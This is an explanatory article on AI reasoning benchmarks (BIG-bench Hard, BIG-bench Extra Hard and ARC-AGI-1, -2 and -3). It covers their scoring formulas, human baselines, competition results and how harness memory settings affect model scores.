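BIG-bench Hard (BBH) is a subset that Mirac Suzgun and colleagues selected in 2022. They removed tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human baseline. They kept only tasks with multiple-choice or exact-match scoring, the two scoring rules that Schaeffer and colleagues blame for most jumps. Then they removed every task on which the best reported model had beaten the average rater. This left 23 tasks with 6,511 questions in total. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) counts 27 tasks because it counts different versions of the same task separately.

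The models had failed these tasks when they had to answer immediately. When Suzgun and colleagues showed them solved examples with written-out reasoning, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks and OpenAI's Codex on 17. The same technique hardly changed scores on MMLU, so BBH depends much more on working through several steps than MMLU does. The improvement on BBH also means that the first results depended partly on how the models were prompted. But it doesn't prove that the models followed the logic of the examples, because *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports that examples with logically invalid reasoning raised BBH scores by similar amounts.

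By early 2025, leading models scored above 90% on BBH, as Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) report in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They had largely mastered several tasks on which no model had beaten chance in 2022, such as tracking shuffled objects. Kazemi and colleagues also found flaws in the test. Eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers, and in a task about recognising shapes from drawing commands, three line commands always mean a triangle.

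### BIG-bench Extra Hard and the harmonic mean

Kazemi and colleagues replaced each BBH task with a harder one that needs similar skills. They repeatedly tested drafts on two of Google's Gemini models and made each task harder until both scored below 70%. For example, BBH has a task on evaluating logical expressions such as "(not True) or False". Making the expressions longer didn't help, because one model wrote Python code to evaluate them. The team then replaced some of the terms with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which code alone cannot evaluate. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge that this method fits the test to the weaknesses of two models, but other models also scored low.

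The finished benchmark, BIG-bench Extra Hard (BBEH), has 200 questions in each task except one, which has 120. Its main score is a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{a_i + 1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, 23, and $a_i$ is the percentage of correct answers on task $i$. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. A very low score on one task makes its fraction large and lowers the result, and high scores on other tasks cannot make up for it. Kazemi and colleagues chose this mean because a general reasoner should be competent at everything, and an ordinary average can hide serious gaps.

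| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects in a long list | 6.5% | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Finding meeting times in several calendars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.5% |
| Judging causes in short stories | 54.0% | 54.5% | 54.0% |
| Recognising sarcasm on Reddit | 38.5% | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| Choosing the funniest cartoon caption | 23.0% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Harmonic mean of all 23 tasks | 6.0 | 6.8 | 44.8 |

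The harmonic mean can reverse the ranking given by an ordinary average. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 averaged 35% across the tasks and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 24%, but R1's harmonic mean was 6.8 and Flash's was 9.8. R1's was lower largely because it scored zero on two tasks, which account for about 59% of the sum in the formula's denominator. If R1 had scored 10% on each, its harmonic mean would have more than doubled, to about 15, while its ordinary average would have risen by less than one point.

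The overall score also depends on the constant: if the team had added 0.1 instead of 1, R1 would have scored about 1.1. Some of the lowest scores may not show a lack of reasoning. When Kazemi and colleagues checked results below chance, they mostly found models that had run out of usable output length before answering. The harmonic mean is a reasonable way to penalise gaps, but it makes the overall score depend heavily on a few near-zero results, which are also the most likely to have a technical cause.

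These scores date from early 2025, so they don't show what current leading models can do. The newer *ReSyn* (2026) trains a small model of about 7 billion parameters on automatically generated puzzles. The model reached 14.29% overall accuracy on BBEH, and it did significantly better on only 7 of the 23 tasks than a program that always gives the task's most common answer.

### What are the tasks a sample of?

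BIG-bench's contributors were mostly people who knew about the project, had an idea that fitted its format and wanted to take part. Their tasks are not a random sample of all intellectual tasks, because nobody has a list of those to draw from. BIG-bench results therefore can't estimate a model's performance on intellectual tasks in general, as a poll of randomly chosen voters can estimate the views of all voters. The reviewers also favoured tasks that models of the time failed, so the collection's difficulty reflects those models as well as the contributors' interests.

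Of the 210 BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues sorted, five are versions of simple arithmetic, four involve matching proverbs, and one is sudoku. If every task counts equally, simple arithmetic gets five times the weight of sudoku. This weighting is an accident of how the tasks were collected, like the extra weight of law in MMLU.

With so many contributors, some individual preferences probably cancel out, and 200 varied tasks are harder to master with one narrow trick than a single task is. But preferences that most contributors share do not cancel, however many people take part. Nearly all the tasks use text, because the project was about language models, and most have answers that a program can check. More tasks from the same kind of contributor would make the average score more stable without making it more representative.

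BIG-bench's average score is meaningful even though its tasks are not a random sample. It shows how models compare on a fixed set of tasks, much as a consumer price index follows a fixed basket of goods. If the questions have not leaked, a large rise over time shows real improvement on those tasks. But a price index is useful because its basket resembles what households buy, whereas BIG-bench's tasks do not represent what any user needs or what intelligence consists of. A score of 60 therefore does not mean that a system can do 60% of intellectual tasks.

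The ranking of models can depend on who submitted the tasks. o3-mini scores far higher than GPT-4o on BBEH overall, but on the three tasks about causation, sarcasm and cartoon captions, GPT-4o averages 38.5% and o3-mini 31.3%. If more humour researchers and fewer programmers had submitted tasks, GPT-4o could have ranked above o3-mini.

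## How do ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 try to measure learning instead of knowledge?

MMLU, AGIEval and BIG-bench measure what a system can do when tested, regardless of how it gained the ability. Developers can therefore raise a system's score by training it on more text or on more questions of the same kind. François Chollet designed ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, to prevent this. Its puzzles require almost no schooling, and each has its own rule, so practicing some puzzles should help little with the others.

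### Why skill alone does not show intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill is evidence of intelligence only if one knows how the system acquired it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it with a general ability that also works on other problems. A machine can play equally well without that ability. Chollet says its developers can "buy" skill by writing their own understanding of the game into the program, or by supplying so much training data that almost every new situation resembles one in the data.

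His simplest example is a lookup table that stores situations from a video game with a good response to each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its response. With unlimited recordings, such a table could master any video game and would still be useless for anything else. OpenAI Five, a system for the game Dota 2, is a less extreme case. It trained on 45,000 years of play, with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and beat top players. Within days of its public release, ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it.

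### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. In simplified form, his formula is:

$$I = \text{average over tasks of} \left[\, \omega \cdot \theta \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E} \,\right]$$

- $\theta$ is *skill*, the level of performance that counts as solving the task.
- $\omega$ is *value*, the importance that the evaluator gives to the task.
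- $P$ stands for *priors*, the knowledge relevant to the task that the system has before training.
- $E$ is *experience*, the relevant new information that the system receives in training.
- $GD$ is *generalisation difficulty*, the extent to which the test requires something that the training examples did not.

Chollet measures the last three with Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program measure that Legg and Hutter also used. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 100 bits long. If the untrained system already supplies 10 of those bits, $P$ is 0.1. If training gives it 20 bits of relevant new information, $E$ is 0.2. Now take the shortest program that gets every training example right. If turning it into a solution for the test takes another 60 bits, even with the help of the system's starting knowledge, $GD$ is 0.6. With $\omega$ and $\theta$ set to 1, the task contributes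 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 2. A system that needed 50 bits of information to reach the same skill would get only 1. (The full formula also averages over the different courses that training can take, and a course that ends in failure adds nothing.)

Built-in knowledge counts against a system in two ways. It raises $P$, and it also lowers $GD$, since a system that starts with the answer doesn't need to generalise.

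Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty ($GD$), the least familiar of these terms, with a program that has to label points on a line. It is given two training examples, −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true, and the shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". That rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which should be labelled true. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. When the shortest rule for the training examples also passes the test, $GD$ is zero and the system gets no credit for the task. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, rewards agents that assume simple patterns.

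Nobody can compute Chollet's formula exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's. ARC deals with some of the formula's terms indirectly and does not measure the rest.

| Term | What Chollet did about it in ARC |
|---|---|
| Skill | Counted the share of tasks solved |
| Value | Gave every task the same weight |
| Priors | Listed the knowledge that the tasks assume, without measuring what a system contains |
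| Experience | Fixed the examples within each task, without measuring earlier practice |
| Generalisation difficulty | Kept test tasks secret, without estimating how difficult each one is |

An ARC score measures skill on tasks designed to make that skill hard to gain through extensive practice. A system that has practised on a million similar puzzles gets the same score as one that has practised on a hundred if they solve the same tasks.

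Even a perfect measurement of learning efficiency might not settle how intelligent a system is. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Chollet doesn't claim that it does. He accepts that many definitions of intelligence can be valid and offers his as a guide for research.

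### One puzzle, from examples to score

Each ARC task shows a few pairs of input and output grids, 3.3 on average, and then a new input grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The test-taker has to choose the new output grid's height and width and fill in every cell.

In one example from a made-up task that resembles Chollet's, the input has a blue line down its right edge and a single red cell far to the left. In the output, the red cell has moved four cells to the right and touches the line. Two rules fit so far: "move red four cells to the right" and "move red towards blue until they touch". The other example rules out the first rule, because the blue line runs along the bottom and the red cell moves down two cells to touch it.

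The test grid has ten columns and eight rows, with a blue line along the bottom. The red shape near the top now has three cells, two side by side and one below the left-hand one. The examples had only one red cell, so they fit both a rule that moves the shape down in one piece and a rule that drops each red cell separately until something stops it. The right-hand cell ends up one row above the lowest red cell under the first rule, and just above the blue line under the second. Most people would probably treat the shape as one object and move it in one piece.

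The two possible answers differ in 2 of 80 cells. If the intended rule is to move the whole shape, the other answer scores zero, because ARC gives a point only for an exact match. Chollet allowed three attempts per test grid to make up for slips and slightly ambiguous tasks. Later versions allow two, which is still enough for a system to submit both answers and get the point without knowing which rule was meant.

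People prefer to move the whole shape because of what Chollet calls *Core Knowledge* priors, a small stock of concepts that people have from birth or acquire very early. ARC assumes four groups of them:

- **Objects.** Cells that touch or share a colour form one thing, which continues to exist when something covers it and can affect other things by contact.
- **Goals.** Some changes look like an attempt to get somewhere, for example by a short route around an obstacle.
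- **Numbers.** People can count, compare and sort small quantities, up to about ten.
- **Geometry.** This covers lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, and being inside or outside something.

ARC's tasks contain no words or pictures of real objects, so a test-taker doesn't need a language or general knowledge. But Chollet acknowledges that researchers still disagree about what people know innately, and that ARC may not capture this knowledge correctly.

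### Hidden puzzles and human testers

The original collection had 1,000 tasks. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), a report on a competition for solving them, lists 400 easier public tasks for training, 400 harder public ones for evaluation, 100 "semi-private" ones and 100 private ones. Testers use the semi-private tasks for commercial models, which run on their owners' computers, and accept some risk of leaks because they have to send the tasks over the internet. The private tasks are for systems that competitors hand over to run offline.

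ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), the benchmark's designers wanted to make tasks less open to brute-force search, widen the useful range of scores and collect their own human test results. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks and public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. The designers calibrated the three evaluation sets against each other, so scores on them should be roughly comparable.

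*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that most of the human testing sessions took place at a venue in San Diego, and that a task qualified if at least two people solved it in at most two attempts. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* notes that nine or ten people attempted each task on average, so a task could qualify even if seven out of nine people failed it. The testing shows that some people can solve each task, but not that a typical person can solve most of them.

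The same problem affects ARC-AGI-1. Only two people tested its private tasks. They scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. According to the forum post, nobody has described how they were chosen. A separate study of 1,729 crowd-workers found much lower averages, 76% on the public training tasks and 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Yet for 99% of the evaluation tasks, at least one of the ten assigned workers found the solution. "Human level" on these tasks can therefore mean anything from 64% to almost 100%, depending on whether it refers to an average worker or a group.

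### From program search to the 2026 competition

The first public contest took place in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Most of the best entries used *program search*. Their developers wrote a small set of grid operations, such as rotating, recolouring and filling, and a computer tried combinations until one turned every example input into its output. Progress was slow for several years.

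ARC Prize (2024), the non-profit that runs the contest, reported that the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. The winning entry, by a team called the ARChitects, used *test-time training*, which means continuing to train a neural network during the test. For each puzzle, the system makes extra examples, for instance by rotating the given pairs or swapping their colours, trains briefly on them, and then produces an answer. This is learning in Chollet's sense, since the system gains skill from the few examples it receives.

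In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks. With 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%. ARC Prize initially put the cheaper run at about $20 per task, which would imply thousands of dollars per task for the more expensive one. Scores had never jumped nearly as much before, but the runs cost so much that the results were weak evidence of efficiency.

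ARC-AGI-2 was initially much harder for these systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the team NVARC won the 2025 competition with only 24.03% on the private tasks, at about $0.20 per task. In December 2025, ARC Prize reported higher scores for commercial systems, which do not have to run on the contest's limited hardware.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 competition | 24.03% | $0.20 |
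| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Poetiq, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |

Poetiq's system is a *refinement* method, in which software repeatedly calls a model to improve its earlier answers. It scored about 16 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 and cost almost 14 times as much. A single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, surpassed it within a few months, reaching 77% in February 2026.

For the 2026 competition, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on the private tasks, within Kaggle's computing limits. ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the target and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. The winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), adds that 3,543 teams took part and that Chen's system used open-source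 AI without internet access. The best competition score had nearly quadrupled in a year. Faisal describes ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated, and ARC Prize has moved on to the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3.

The cost figures don't measure efficiency as Chollet defines it. His formula divides by prior knowledge and experience, and he mentions computing and energy costs only as possible additions. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and treats the relationship as a key measure of efficiency. Vahdati and colleagues found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand, and concluded that this supports Chollet's theory. But a system can be very cheap to run after training on an enormous number of puzzles, so cost per task doesn't show how efficiently it learned.

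### Training on look-alike puzzles

Chollet wanted tasks that "do not lend themselves well to artificially generating new data". This part of the design has largely failed. NVARC made heavy use of *synthetic data*, puzzles that a computer generates to resemble ARC's. Training on these puzzles can teach a network common transformations before it sees the hidden tasks, and the score doesn't show how much of this training a system has had. In Chollet's terms, part of NVARC's score came from experience.

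NVARC's result supports the claim that it can solve new puzzles of this type, since the hidden tasks were new to the system and its synthetic practice did not contain their answers. In fairness to NVARC, people also come to the test with years of experience of shapes and objects. But the result doesn't establish that NVARC learns efficiently, because that depends on the amount of practice.

Commercial models may also have been trained on ARC material. ARC Prize's testing software sends the grids as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours. ARC Prize found that Gemini 3, in its written reasoning, still referred to the digits by the colours that ARC's own display gives them, such as green for 3, so ARC material was almost certainly in its training data. This is much weaker than evidence of leaked answers, because over a thousand ARC tasks are public and Chollet expected test-takers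 to use the training ones. It does show that the model had learned the format, which helps most on a test that is meant to be unfamiliar.

Small specialised models are stronger evidence that practice can replace general ability. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a model with 75 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, that the company trained only on ARC data. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The model solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks, compared with the crowd-workers' average of 64%, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Part of that drop must come from ARC-AGI-2's harder puzzles, so the drop does not show how much of the model's skill was specific to ARC-AGI-1.

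The result contradicts Chollet's 2019 suggestion that a human-level ARC solver would be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to earlier hopes for chess programs. Cognizant's model does better than the average worker on these puzzles, but it has no language and cannot do any other task. Cognizant reported the score itself and used public tasks, which its developers could study while designing the model. However, Faisal reports that another model of about the same size, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, which uses tasks that are not public. That score is higher than the winning score of 2025.

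### Trial and error, and unintended rules

In 2025, after o3's result, Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud objected that ARC tasks reward *massive trialling*, which means trying huge numbers of combinations of known operations and keeping one that fits the examples. They pointed out that in most real problems, nobody supplies the right operations in advance, and people often cannot test a solution before acting on it. A system that succeeds on ARC by trialling might therefore fail elsewhere.

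Trial and error becomes less practical as the rule gets longer. With 50 possible operations, there are 125,000 sequences of three steps, which a computer can check quickly, but about 39 trillion sequences of eight. ARC-AGI-2's designers tried to make puzzles on which blind search is impractical. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger tested how well a program could do without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, looks for short programs that reproduce the examples, using hand-written pattern-matchers to guide the search. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using about 30 seconds of processor time per task. The third-placed entry of 2025 solved roughly the same share of the private tasks.

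AlexNot solved about an eighth of the tasks with a guided search through operations its developers had built in, which partly supports Pfister and Jud. The result also raises a problem for Chollet's theory, because by his definition a task has little or no generalisation difficulty if a short program that fits the examples also solves the test. This evidence is only suggestive, since AlexNot's programs may not be the shortest possible. But nobody has shown that ARC's tasks have the generalisation difficulty that his formula rewards most.

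Still, 13% is far from 91%, and higher scores require a system to guess well which combinations to try. People also solve the puzzles by combining familiar ideas such as symmetry and contact. The objection is therefore a weak explanation of the best scores, but a much stronger reason for caution about what they imply for other kinds of work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the definition itself is so closely tied to one class of abstraction puzzle that the benchmark may measure aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. Chollet himself listed the lack of established validity among ARC's weaknesses and called for studies of whether scores predict success at other activities.

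A correct grid also doesn't show that the system found the intended rule. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid for puzzles from ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles grouped by concept. When the puzzles came as text, the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. For instance, a rule that refers to the digits that stand for colours, instead of to objects, may give the right answer on one test grid but fail on another.

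When the puzzles came as images instead of text, accuracy fell sharply, but many of the rules the models stated were the intended ones, which they then failed to apply correctly. Exact-match scoring can therefore overstate a model's grasp of a concept when the puzzle is given as text and understate it when the puzzle is given as an image. This evidence is indirect, because the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. Most ARC tasks have only one test grid, and adding more would allow a better check, because a superficial rule is less likely to solve five grids than one.

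## What does ARC-AGI-3 add, and what do its scores show?

In ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, the test-taker has to gather evidence by acting, whereas ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give all the evidence at the start. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small turn-based games, called *environments*, which come with no explanation of their aims.

### What a player sees and does

In an environment called cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another pours paint. To win, the player has to copy a small picture shown in the top left corner by turning the bucket the right way before pouring. The player starts out knowing none of this and sees only coloured cells.

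Every screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 possible colours, as ARC Prize explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player takes one action per turn, and depending on the environment, the choices include up to five keys, an undo action and a click on any cell. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't help. People play on a screen, while models first receive a short prompt stating that they are playing a game and should try to win, and then receive the grid as text.

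Each environment has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. The designers assumed only the kind of Core Knowledge that ARC-AGI-1 assumes, plus simple physics such as gravity and bouncing. They excluded letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

ARC Prize wants the environments to test four abilities, which in cd82 would look like this:

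- **Exploration:** pressing keys to find out what they do.
- **Modelling:** turning those observations into rules that predict what will happen next.
- **Goal-setting:** working out that the picture in the corner is something to copy.
- **Planning and execution:** choosing a sequence of turns and dips, and correcting it when something unexpected happens.

"Goal-setting" overstates what the player does, because each level's designer fixed the win condition in advance and the player has to discover it.

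According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did not form a full model of how the ARC-AGI-3 game cd82 works. By its sixth move, it had identified the keys that rotated the bucket and poured paint, but it never inferred that it had to line up the bucket before pouring.

### Hidden games and random players

ARC Prize published 25 of the environments as a demonstration. The rest are 55 semi-private and 55 fully private environments, which have the same uses as in the earlier versions. The private environments are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practising on the public ones should help less than it did with ARC-AGI-2.

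To prevent wins by luck, the developers tested each environment with a program that pressed keys at random. An environment passed only if the program won no level after the tutorial in a run of a million steps. The developers also mapped each level as a network, with a point for every state of the game and an arrow for every action, and used it to estimate how often a random player would win. The limit was one win in 10,000 tries. Tutorial levels could be easier. For example, a random player wins the first level of the environment ls20 once in 355 tries.

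The check that environments differ from each other is less strict. The designers considered two environments too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Two identical environments would only just count as too similar, because one program that solves both would be exactly half as long as two copies of it.

### How well people do

ARC Prize paid members of the public $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session in San Francisco, plus $5 for each environment they solved. It recorded 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate environments. (ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives 458 participants.) About ten people tried each environment, with one attempt each. An environment qualified if at least two people completed every level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

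ARC Prize's summary of the result, "100% solvable by humans", doesn't describe a typical player, as was also the case with ARC-AGI-2. Across the 25 public environments, its figures total 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) ended in a full solution. All ten players solved the environment r11l, but only two of 14 solved bp35. Success rates on the private environments may well be lower, since ARC Prize describes them as significantly harder for people too. The published figures contradict the claim in Alberto's July 2026 commentary, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that people reliably score above 90%.

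### From actions to a score

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they used and takes the one in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. If that person needed $h$ actions on level $l$ and the agent needed $a$, the level score is:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

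Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time or run code between moves without lowering its score.

The formula published in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the 1.15 cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32, although the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize states in its scoring documentation that a level can earn at most 1.15, so the cap must apply after squaring. An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.

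The score for an environment with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, is:

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l \, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Each level's weight is its number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The first fraction is a ceiling that stops very fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished later ones. The total score, $T$, is the plain average over all environments in the set $D$:

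$$T = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{e \in D} E_e$$

Suppose an agent plays a five-level environment. It matches the baseline on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the next two, and never completes the last.

| Level (and weight) | Human actions ÷ agent actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
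| 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| Total: 15 | | | 4.75 |

The agent completed four of the five levels, or 80%, but its environment score is 4.75/15, or about 32%. Weighting the levels lowers 80% to 67%, because the level it did not complete has the largest weight. Including efficiency without squaring it lowers the score to 43%, and squaring it lowers the score to 32%.

ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise trial and error, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. Trial and error had won a 2025 contest on a preview version. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and then tried lots of them. It scored 12.58%, but its performance collapsed once the organisers added efficiency to the scoring, according to Tim Scarfe's interview with its developers.

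To save money, testers also stop an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. ARC Prize calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. However, an agent that is stopped also loses its chance at the later levels. This may rarely change a score much, but an agent that needed six times the baseline on the first of five levels and then played as efficiently as people would score zero instead of about 94%.

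### The change of baseline in April

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players and the cap was 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median and raised the cap to 115%. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice ruled out the shortest solution, so the old baseline partly rewarded luck. Under the old cap, a player who fell short of the baseline on one level could not reach 100%, even if they were far better than it on every other level. The two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

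An AI can score 100% on ARC-AGI-3 without matching the median player's efficiency on every level. In a five-level environment, an agent that earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels can use about 19% more actions than the baseline on the last and still score 100%. ARC Prize says otherwise, but its description was true only under the old cap.

### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

Every frontier model scored below 1% at launch. In the first published results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%. After the April changes, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. The table shows later scores on the semi-private environments, including those that ARC Prize announced on 4 December, as Faisal reports them. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's common setup for all models, and the Provider Adapter uses features from the model's developer.

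| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The squared penalty explains little of why the early scores were so low. Because of the cut-off, any agent that completes a level has used at most five times the baseline, so removing the square could raise its score at most fivefold. Opus 4.6 would still have scored no more than 2.5%.

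The models mostly failed to understand the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning during them. Besides failures like the one in cd82, the models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, a game about key combinations, for the bat-and-ball game Breakout and wasted its moves following the wrong rules.

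The Kaggle competition had a separate ranking on the fully private environments. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won with 72.56%. According to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, 4,923 teams took part and Fields Model came second, 1.40 points behind. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. These teams built their systems for this benchmark, so by ARC Prize's reasoning their scores partly measure the developers' ingenuity.

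### What the harness keeps between turns

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same environments, depending on what information it could retain from one move to the next.

With the Standard harness, the model writes a visible reply on each turn, and the harness includes that reply in later turns. The model can therefore leave itself notes, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. When OpenAI tested this setup in July, the harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the limit allows about 42 screens, but some games run to hundreds of moves.

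The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and passes it back on the next turn. When the conversation gets too long, the adapter summarises the older part instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness measures how models compare under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

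Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much memory mattered.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning switched off, there should be little private reasoning to carry over, so most of the gain in that row presumably comes from the better handling of the history. In the Standard column, a little reasoning gave a worse result than none, possibly because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply,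 which the Standard harness does keep.

TNW's headline is overstated, though, because the model also mattered. In July, OpenAI tested its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public environments, and the same two memory features raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored much higher on the harder semi-private environments without either feature. The fair comparison is on the Standard harness, where OpenAI's top score rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses.

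The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with Opus 5's 30.2%. But Sol's figure comes from the public environments, which ARC Prize never uses for official scores. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public environments and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

### Which help is fair?

ARC Prize originally refused to use any special harness for official scores, arguing that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need one. Its main evidence came from tests before launch, in which researchers built harnesses for three environments (ls20, ft09 and vc33) and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python code to search its record of earlier screens and moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the environment tr87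 but stayed at 0% on bp35.

ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses work on environments their designers have seen and fail on others, but the example supports this less well than it seems to. tr87 isn't one of the three environments the researchers worked on, so the 97.1% may itself be a success on an unfamiliar game. bp35 is also much harder for people, who fully solved it in two of 14 attempts, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The Duke result does show that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play through the text interface, since it did both to win. Alexis Fox, one of the Duke harness's designers, and colleagues later won the competition's best paper prize with a method that also lets a model search its full history with code.

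A high score on the public environments proves little. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues reported 98.98% for a harness that has Anthropic's models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens in the game. ARC Prize has not verified that result.

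After OpenAI's criticism in July, Chollet changed which harnesses he would accept. According to The Decoder, he ruled out those made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that this makes comparisons between companies less even, but considers it acceptable if everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses.

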